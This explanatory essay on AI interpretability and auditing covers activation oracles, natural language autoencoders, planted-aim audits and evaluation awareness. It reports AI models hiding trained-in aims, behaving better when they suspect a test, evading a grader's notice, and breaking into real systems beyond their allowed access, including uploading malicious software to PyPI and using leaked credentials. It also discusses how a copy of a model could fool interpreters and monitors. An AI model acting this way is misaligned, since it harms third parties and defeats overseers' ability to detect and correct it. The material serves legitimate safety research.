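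If the trend has continued, it is a problem for a chain of interpreters. Small steps were meant partly to keep each new model familiar to the one inspecting it, but a familiar model is also likely to share the inspector's blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a small example among interpreters that read activations. In an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, an interpreter built from a model with a fixation on Italian food was bad at detecting that fixation in its subject, but could detect a fixation on military submarines. An interpreter built from the submarine model had the opposite problem.

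Using models from several companies would presumably help, but less than one might expect, because Goel and colleagues already compared models from different developers. Auditors might get more independent results by combining different kinds of methods, such as a probe, a person reading transcripts, and an AI that runs experiments.

### Judging research when no one knows the answer

The automated researchers at Anthropic could send each idea to a server and get a score. Auditors wouldn't have a score like this for most of their decisions, such as which method to trust, which strange result to follow up, and when to stop looking. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgment by giving models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better.

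Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. One proposal was to measure whether an AI can attack a monitoring system more easily after working inside it. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

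Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than guessing. Those two were among the best models at other work, so greater ability doesn't seem to guarantee good judgment of research.

Baig and colleagues found two faults that explain some of this. Models changed their estimates by as much as 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better when the proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of those pairs.

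With only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten points, so the results are a poor guide to which model is best. Baig and colleagues think future models could match the researchers.

OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since come first on another test of research judgment, *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on "experimental research taste". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi suggests that the test may be more about designing experiments, that Astra may have seen some of the material before, and that the test has other serious problems. A model that designs experiments well may still be bad at choosing which projects are worth doing. Such a model would suit a chain in which people set the questions and AIs do the work, as long as people can still tell which questions matter.

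The human scores are a reason to worry about training an interpreter on expert judgment, because on ordinary decisions there may be no reliable human answer for it to learn. Before the discussions, researchers who looked at the same proposals agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for opinions that people held strongly after a discussion. The 77% is for pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one proposal seemed clearly better.

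A reader commenting on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, people had about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. A halt would give both more time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% with brief reasoning to 60% at maximum effort, but none of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved consistently with more reasoning.

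## Models that put another model's internal states into words

An interpreter can work only with what people give it, however long it thinks. In an audit, unlike in the oversight games, that would include the subject's activations. Researchers have trained models that take these activations as input and describe them in plain English. These models are the most direct form of AI interpreter that anyone has built.

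### Asking questions about activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions, in words, about another model's activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the subject, the model whose activations it will be asked about. A researcher runs the subject on some text and saves its activations at, say, three tokens. She then gives the oracle a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" and adds one saved activation to the oracle's own activations at each of the first three question marks.

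The team trained each oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the subject's instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. Most required the oracle to give the words just before or after the saved activations, because any text can supply such examples. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion weights took about ten hours on one advanced chip.

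One test used 20 versions of Gemma, a Google model, that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the team taught models facts about 100 invented people and then showed them only a person's name. The oracles were asked for that person's favourite food or sport, and were right about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Untrained copies of the open models were right about 5% of the time. The oracles had trained only on the original models, which had not been taught these facts, so some of the correct answers must have come from the activations.

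Karvonen and colleagues warned that the oracles often guess wrong. The oracles also answer when they have little evidence, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that about half of an oracle's answers were too vague to be useful. Many of its successes could come from what they call text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby words from the activations and then answers as anyone reading those words would. This doesn't help an auditor, who already has the text.

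One test used 54 fragments of reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". Each fragment could follow either a complete maths problem or one with a missing measurement, so the words were the same but the model's situation was different. The oracle, the model that puts these internal states into words, gave the same verdict in both situations for 53 of the 54 fragments. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept outputting "10" and "12", even when the answer was −8369.

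Karvonen and Nanda then both worked on an improved version. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that some of the bad scores came from the oracles answering "no" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time. But it had still detected a difference, since it leaned more strongly towards "yes" for a sycophantic case than for an ordinary one in 83% of comparisons.

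Better training questions also made the oracles less vague and less likely to invent things, though they still often did. Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight replies agree. In a secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left an answer in only about a fifth of cases. It wouldn't catch a wrong answer that the oracle gives every time, such as "10".

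### Turning an activation into text and back

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer, and the wording of a question can help the oracle guess the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that needs neither questions nor answers. The researchers start with three copies of one model. They leave the first, the subject, unchanged. The second, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. The verbalizer and reconstructor together form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

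Write h for the activation (a long list of numbers), z for the verbalizer's text, and R(z) for the reconstructor's attempt. Training tries to make this error as small as possible:

error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The expression ‖h − R(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between each number in h and its counterpart in R(z). The verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that helped the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately. The reconstructor learns by having its output corrected directly against the original activation, which is always available.

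The team reports the result as the share of variation explained:

share explained = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average activation)

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15, the share of the error removed is 0.7. The team's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The error formula doesn't require the text to be in English, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the rebuilding got better. So the team told Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage, and first trained both parts on these summaries. They then penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from where it had started. This keeps the text readable. But as the commentator Philipp Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026), the text sounds like a train of thought partly because Opus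 4.5 was imagining one.

The team's first example is a rhyming couplet, because earlier circuit tracing had shown that Claude picks its rhyme in advance. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and ran the verbalizer on the activation at the end of the line. The verbalizer's output repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, although Opus hadn't yet written the word.

To check that this was part of Opus's plan, the researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to Opus's own activation at that point in the poem. When they added enough of it, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

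The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6. The edit might also have just pushed the model towards saying "mouse".

Another experiment avoids that last problem. The team asked Opus for a random odd number, but the instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, while the NLA's text did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and added the difference as before, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how Opus interpreted the situation. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

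### What the NLA found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the NLA when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's text mentioned Russian even before the user's message mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. Opus still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and later found such examples. This is good evidence for the method, because the NLA led them to something they could check without it.

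Its best-known finding concerns evaluation awareness. In one safety test, Opus learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, which Opus could use to blackmail him. In one run of the test, Opus did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never suggested that the scenario was a test. But the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

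To measure how often Opus showed awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Opus's side of each transcript and ran the NLA on each. Another model graded the resulting texts, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 texts clearly referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the model on 97% of them.

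Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the NLA found signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude would do destructive things while coding. Claude did not mention a test in any of them. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding ability, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

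Nobody knows what Opus believed, so the team checked whether the figure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. It also rose when they directly strengthened Opus's internal signal for being tested, and fell when they weakened it. These checks support using the NLA to compare tests.

The percentages themselves mean much less because they depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If each token had an independent 0.6% chance of counting as aware, 26% of transcripts would count as aware after 50 tokens, and 95% would after 500. The method can also miss awareness that Claude states openly. In the blackmail test, Claude mentioned its suspicions in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, probably because the 50 tokens the researchers read were rarely near the sentence where Claude mentioned them.

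### Finding a planted aim

The team also tested the NLA in an alignment audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted aim, so they knew the right answer. Anthropic had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. For example, these systems supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

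The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the subject and use various tools. To win, it had to discover that the subject knew about these biases and was exploiting them; noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. With the NLA but no access to the training data, the agent won 12–15% of the time. Without the NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

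The NLA made the agent at least four times as likely to succeed, but it still failed about six times out of seven. Repeating the audit might help. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one correct report about three-quarters of the time. But people would still have to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones.

Some details of the experiment favoured the NLA. Its makers trained it on a layer near the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for these biases. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the scoring systems behind them. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read. When agents could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, they found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. The NLA is most useful when no document reveals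 the model's aim, which may well be the usual situation when developers didn't intend that aim.

### Why accurate rebuilding isn't enough

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the NLA's text can lead to the right activation without being true. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so training could produce false descriptions from which the reconstructor still recovers the activation. Suppose two librarians share a catalogue in which every title is wrong. When one writes down a title, the other always fetches the right book, but a reader who believes the catalogue will be wrong about every book.

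Some evidence already suggests that identifying an activation and describing it are different skills. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system that Chalnev built independently. The system's texts were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes classified the same activations better than the system did, and Chalnev took the high score to show mostly that the cycle was working, "not that the descriptions are good".

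Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their NLA used a private code by paraphrasing its texts, shuffling the paragraphs and translating the texts into French. The reconstructor did nearly as well as before. This is evidence against a private code, but it doesn't show that what the texts say is true.

The texts contain some false statements. In the couplet example, the NLA quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean history, it got the general subject right but named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The team found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it came up at several neighbouring tokens. They could check claims about the text in front of the model, but had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking, which is what an auditor most wants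 to know.

A description can also leave out something important and still score well. If a hidden aim accounts for 1% of the variation in a model's activations, an NLA that never mentions it loses at most one percentage point of explained variation. That loss is small compared with the 20% or more that even the best NLAs leave unexplained.

The NLA's makers admit most of this. They call it a black box because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence, and the verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't contain. They also worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. They recommend using the NLA to generate hypotheses and testing them by other means, as they did with the Russian replies.

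The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so verbalizing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens. A person would need about six weeks of full-time work to read them. In practice, auditors choose a few places to look or have another AI read the results.

### Tests with known answers

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether NLAs help with auditing. Mossing also worked on the original method. One test gave Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, clerical jobs that it couldn't finish because a tool was broken, and used the cases where it made up a result without saying so. The NLA's texts sometimes contained phrases like "mock license records", which suggests that Qwen had represented its answer as fake. The test flagged only about 1% of honest transcripts, though the results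 varied a lot between training runs.

The NLA also helped Qwen guess when a book was written or what an author's native language was. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with the NLA's descriptions than with the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still from the text alone. So an interpreter stronger than its subject may gain little from an NLA on questions like these, while a weaker one has more to gain because it can't count on working out the answer by itself.

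The researchers also tested whether the NLA's text could show why Qwen had made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers asked it again without the square to see whether the square had misled it. A judge then tried to work out the same thing from the NLA's text. The judge's score improved early in the NLA's training and then stayed about the same, whatever the researchers did to improve the NLA.

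They suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances. They also cite a study by Karvonen and others at Anthropic, in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious limit for auditors, who often want to make such predictions.

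All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training, but some fell later, even though the reconstructions kept getting more accurate. This is the most direct evidence that explanations can become less useful as reconstruction improves.

One fix is to reward true statements as well. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges. Doing it only for the last 50 rounds made the checkable claims more accurate without much loss elsewhere. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead trained the verbalizer with a reconstructor that predicts the whole range of activations that would fit a text. This slowed the growth in invented claims. Both fixes reduce errors that people can detect, but they may do less to reduce false claims about the model's reasoning.

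### Which model does the reading?

The proposal has an earlier, trusted AI interpret a later one, but an NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the subject. In the audit with the planted aim, they started as copies of the model that had been trained to hide that aim, and the researchers say they would do the same with a model in public use.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are better at explaining themselves than at explaining other models. The model to be explained was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights. They trained several models to describe what each of its features responds to, using existing descriptions as the correct answers, and then tested the trained models on new features and on whole activations.

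| Model that writes the explanations | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the subject itself | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another company | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with an untrained converter | 64 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained converter | 74 | 34 |

The feature scores measure how closely the explanations matched the existing descriptions. The whole-activation scores measure how well the explanations predicted when a similar pattern would appear. Both are out of 100.

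The largest Llama has about nine times as many weights as the subject but was worse at explaining it. Its activations have a different format from the subject's, so it needed a converter, and it did much better when the researchers trained the converter in advance. Li and colleagues think similar activations make a model better at explaining the subject. The earlier Llama's results fit this, since it explained its successor about as well as the successor explained itself.

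Models also had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Before training, Qwen3 8B predicted exactly how removing a hint would affect its own answer only 9% of the time. Training raised this to 83%, while Llama 3.1 8B, given the same training, was right about Qwen 58% of the time. So a model doesn't automatically predict its own behaviour well, but it is easier to train to do this than another model is.

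### A copy of the suspect

If an interpreter has to resemble its subject to read it well, the best interpreter may be a copy of the system being audited. But a copy is also the most likely to share the subject's faults, and may miss them for that reason. One interpreter with a fixation on Italian food tended to miss the same fixation in its subject.

Even an honest copy can confuse an auditor, because it may answer from what it learned in training rather than from the activations it is given. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle built from Qwen3, a Chinese model, what the model was hiding about the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle gave relevant answers, but it had learned about the protests in its own training. On some topics of this kind, it revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations. The verbalizer in the audit with the planted aim may also have drawn on its training,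 since it started as a copy of a model that knew about the Oxford study. A verbalizer built from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would have been a fairer test of how much the activations reveal.

A copy might also share the subject's hidden aim and protect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation fully, so it may report honestly even if the subject would lie. It sees only one activation, without the surrounding conversation, so it has less information with which to construct a lie. The reward doesn't depend on what people believe, so their mistaken labels can't mislead the verbalizer as they could the reporter in the vault example.

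The audit supports this reply to some extent. Anthropic had trained the subject to conceal its aim, and a copy of it revealed the aim anyway. But nobody had trained the subject to resist being made into a verbalizer, and it was far too weak to plan for that possibility. A superintelligence might foresee that people would use its copies as interpreters. To protect its aim, a copy could describe everything else accurately and omit the aim, which would barely lower its score.

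As with probes, developers could also make the method unreliable themselves. Dubach argues that it stays reliable only as long as nobody uses it to train the subject.

The best solution may be to use an earlier version of the subject as the interpreter. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original models, and the oracles could still read the altered ones. Anthropic usually builds its NLAs from versions saved early in a model's later training, and the NLAs seem to work on other versions too, although the team hasn't studied this carefully. These findings and the earlier Llama's good results are encouraging for a chain of interpreters. Auditors might be able to read a finished model using a version saved before its bad aim developed.

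To build an interpreter from a version of the model that predates a particular aim, auditors would have to know roughly when the aim developed. The model also couldn't have changed so much since then that the interpreter no longer worked. Auditors could build interpreters from several saved versions and look for the point where their descriptions start to differ. But a difference could mean either that the model had acquired a new aim or that the older interpreter could no longer describe the model's internal states accurately.

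## What partial inspection has found, and what can be done with a finding

When interpreters disagree, an auditor can tell which one is right only if she already knows what is in the model. Researchers therefore practise on models with a planted aim, so that they can check findings against a known answer. Companies have also begun to inspect the internals of their own models, where no such answer is available.

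### Searching for a planted aim

The model that had read about the invented Oxford study comes from a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. Four teams of researchers had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data discovered its hidden aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The training data may have helped more than the weights, since AI agents that can search that data find the study almost immediately.

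AI agents have since taken over much of the searching. Anthropic's Petri, for example, turns a short idea for a test into a long conversation with the subject model. But researchers had only a few planted aims to test such agents on, so an agent that did well might have done so only because it suited one particular model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for this purpose. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering people, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation. Half learned the habit from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned it from 40,000 documents describing invented tests in which PRISM-4 showed the habit. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder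 method trains a model to copy evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalises confessions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the subject and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
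| A second AI that writes many texts for the subject to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that gets the subject to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that writes the first words of the subject's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the subject's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a varied batch of prompts to catch the subject unprepared, without examining its internals. When the agent had to use the same techniques without a second AI, it did no better than with chat alone.

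Petri's records lowered the agent's overall score but helped it find some habits. The agent discovered that a subject deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 audits with the records, compared with 17 without them. For a habit concerning animal welfare, the records lowered the score from 60 to 37. An auditor would probably do best to run audits both with and without the records.

Interpretability tools helped only with the easier models. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles were among the best, and sparse autoencoders hardly helped. On the harder models, tools that had been useful elsewhere often made the agent perform worse.

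Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool that gave good evidence when they tested it alone could still fail to help the agent. The agent might barely use the tool, miss the useful output among the noise, or fail to see what that output implied. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better auditor might get more out of the same evidence.

### What a planted aim leaves out

The results depend heavily on how the team planted the habit. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 87% of audits when the subject had learned the habit from documents and received the milder training. The same tool gave little advantage when the subject had learned the habit from conversations and received the stronger training.

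Nobody knows which of these methods, if either, resembles how an aim would arise on its own. Developers plant a habit with brief extra training on one subject. An aim that grew over all of training might be spread through the network and mixed with ordinary abilities, which would make it harder to find. Or it might be easier to find, because nobody would have trained the model not to reveal it.

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to find it, so the test also doesn't show how often the agent would flag a model that has none. In a real audit there may be nothing to find. Suppose a company audits 100 models, five of which have a hidden aim, and its agent catches 58% of those but also flags 20% of the others. It would flag about 22 models, and about three of them would have a hidden aim.

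The planted models also hide their secrets only because people trained them to. None of them predicted an audit and planned for it, as a superintelligence might.

### Models that suspect a test

When auditing real models, Anthropic has often used their internals to study evaluation awareness. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in 2025 the company found Claude Sonnet 4.5 far better than earlier models at recognising tests. This made its good behaviour hard to interpret, because it might have behaved well only when it thought someone was watching.

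Researchers can use steering to test whether a model behaves better when it suspects a test. They find the direction in the activations that goes with this suspicion, weaken it while the model runs, and see whether the model behaves worse. Nanda pointed out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better than more complicated methods in Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet. According to Transformer, Anthropic concluded that the model's behaviour wasn't malicious, since people also behave better when they think somebody cares. That conclusion is fair to the model, but an auditor still needs to know how the model behaves when it isn't being watched.

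A related experiment suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behavior a lot. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing the models' remarks about being tested led them to take more covert actions, and adding such remarks led them to take fewer.

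*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview's internals suggested it privately suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The model also mentioned tests in its written reasoning about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 had. Anthropic attributed this increase mostly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

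The audit also looked at what happened inside the model when it misbehaved. *White-Box Interpretability* lists features that Anthropic's sparse autoencoder found, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels are researchers' summaries of what makes a feature active, so they don't show that the model felt guilty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a more useful discovery, that during one training episode the model seemed to work out internally how to keep its grader from noticing what it had done, but wrote none of this in its reasoning.

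Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold it back from wide staff use for 24 hours for an alignment review, a step it had never taken before, and the model passed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's best-aligned model by essentially every available measure, but also reports problems in the company's safety processes that came to light only after staff had begun using the model. Anthropic then decided against a general release because the model was so good at hacking, not because of what the audit had found inside it.

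The audit of Mythos 5, a later model, found that it sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's internals showed awareness that these actions were transgressive. So the auditors had identified the right kind of fault but didn't foresee how severe it could become.

### Four break-ins by Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave it to them. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

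The model repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that it believed this. By September the company thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

The best evidence came from stopping the record of the incident at various points and running the model again. Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet but didn't do so while attacking it. When investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

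Next, the investigators edited the record just before Mythos 5 committed to the attack. When they strengthened the signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

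A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that having started the attack made the model more likely to continue.

These experiments rely on copying and replaying the model, as auditors of a halted system could, and don't require anyone to understand its activations.

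The investigators learned less from reading the activations. They used an NLA, a tool that turns activations into text, on 234 actions where Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's text indicated that the surroundings were real. Using another tool, they found that activations associated with words like "perhaps" were slightly more common when the model was describing a simulation (11.6%) than in comparable text (8.2%). Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive. The 19% would mean more if we knew how often an NLA writes "real" about a model that is in a simulation.

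The NLA also sometimes described Mythos 5 as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the NLA may only have been describing the text. The company's researchers trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the interpretability results, because they had more experience with the first two.

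### An earlier Claude reviews a later one

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the attacks. One monitor was based on Claude Opus 4.8, which predates Mythos 5, so the test resembles the proposed arrangement, except that the monitor read text instead of activations. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the investigators showed it only the actions. Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation had persuaded the monitor too.

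Hiding the subject's reasoning from the interpreter is an obvious remedy, but it can also hide evidence of an attack. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system, eventually noticed a real company's name, and wrote that it had gone out of bounds. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed this attack if the model hadn't written about the harm. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, might have caught both cases, though probably with more false alarms.

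Claude also did much of the search for further incidents. A first scan of the records flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the flagged ones. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 380 years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as bad.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that catches only 80% of incidents would still find all four known ones about 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

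SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic has since added tests based on these incidents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating them too. The four cases don't include one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took unauthorised actions there as well.

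### After the alarm goes off

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It that people wouldn't know what to do if an audit did find something. An alarm could detect a dangerous thought, but people still wouldn't know how to build an AI without such thoughts. They compare this to hallucination, where a model confidently makes things up. The problem is well known, but no engineer can remove the part of a model responsible for it.

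If inspection raises an alarm about one of the AI's thoughts, some people expect developers to train the AI until the alarm stops, which may only teach it to hide the thought. Experiments support this concern. When researchers penalised models for writing about their plans to cheat, some stopped writing about the plans but kept cheating.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that training might teach an AI to fool itself. Mythos 5 makes this somewhat plausible, because its reasoning was badly biased but Anthropic found no evidence that it knew it was being misleading. If it believed its own reasoning, a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong.

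They also think training can't remove the underlying problem. An AI that wants something different from what its operators want would get more of it by subverting them, and an AI that is good at noticing advantages will tend to notice this one. This argument is about mature AIs with preferences of their own. Claude's break-ins don't test it, because each model was still trying to solve the exercise people had given it.

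Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training against the alarm, a company can still respond to a finding by stopping, looking for the cause, changing the training without using the detector, or showing others the evidence.

### Stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether everyone would stop after a warning. Companies sometimes do, as when OpenAI withdrew a model that had escaped its sandbox, but the history of Mythos 5 is a reason to doubt that everyone would.

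Anthropic trained two versions of it. One had practised on tasks that were impossible to do properly, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The other had not, and it did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now says leaving out those exercises was a mistake. Most real warnings will probably be weak like this one, and there will be a commercial reason to discount them.

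A developer who discards a model and trains a new one also has to be careful about how often she does so. Suppose a detector misses one dangerous model in ten, and every model she trains is dangerous. If she keeps trying until one passes, there is a 65% chance that a dangerous model will pass within ten attempts. This is still much safer than training against the detector, which gives the model thousands of small corrections towards whatever the detector misses. But the detector loses some of its value each time she uses it to choose a model.

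### Tracing the cause and retraining

Looking for the cause works best when the fault is simple. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an early Claude Opus 4.6 was answering English messages in Russian, and they could trace this to badly translated training examples. Developers can correct such examples without changing the NLA.

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for similar behaviour and found that in about 0.025% of episodes the model had done something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that the setting was simulated. Many of these episodes involved tasks on imitation websites where a flaw made the intended solution impossible. For example, the model guessed passwords or paid with a colleague's card.

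The excuse was true in training, and Anthropic suspects that models trained so heavily in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training didn't seem to be rewarding it. The company found no single root cause, and has since repaired or removed many of the faulty tasks.

The company could still reduce the fault without fully explaining it. Researchers resumed training from a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through, adding a wider range of exercises in behaving well. They then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The saved version averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra exercises about 2.8. The exercises reward a model for stopping when it should, not for avoiding detection by an interpretability tool, so they give it less reason to hide anything.

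Newer models have improved too. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In a test of whether models try to leave a sandbox, the rates were 59%, 15% and zero, respectively.

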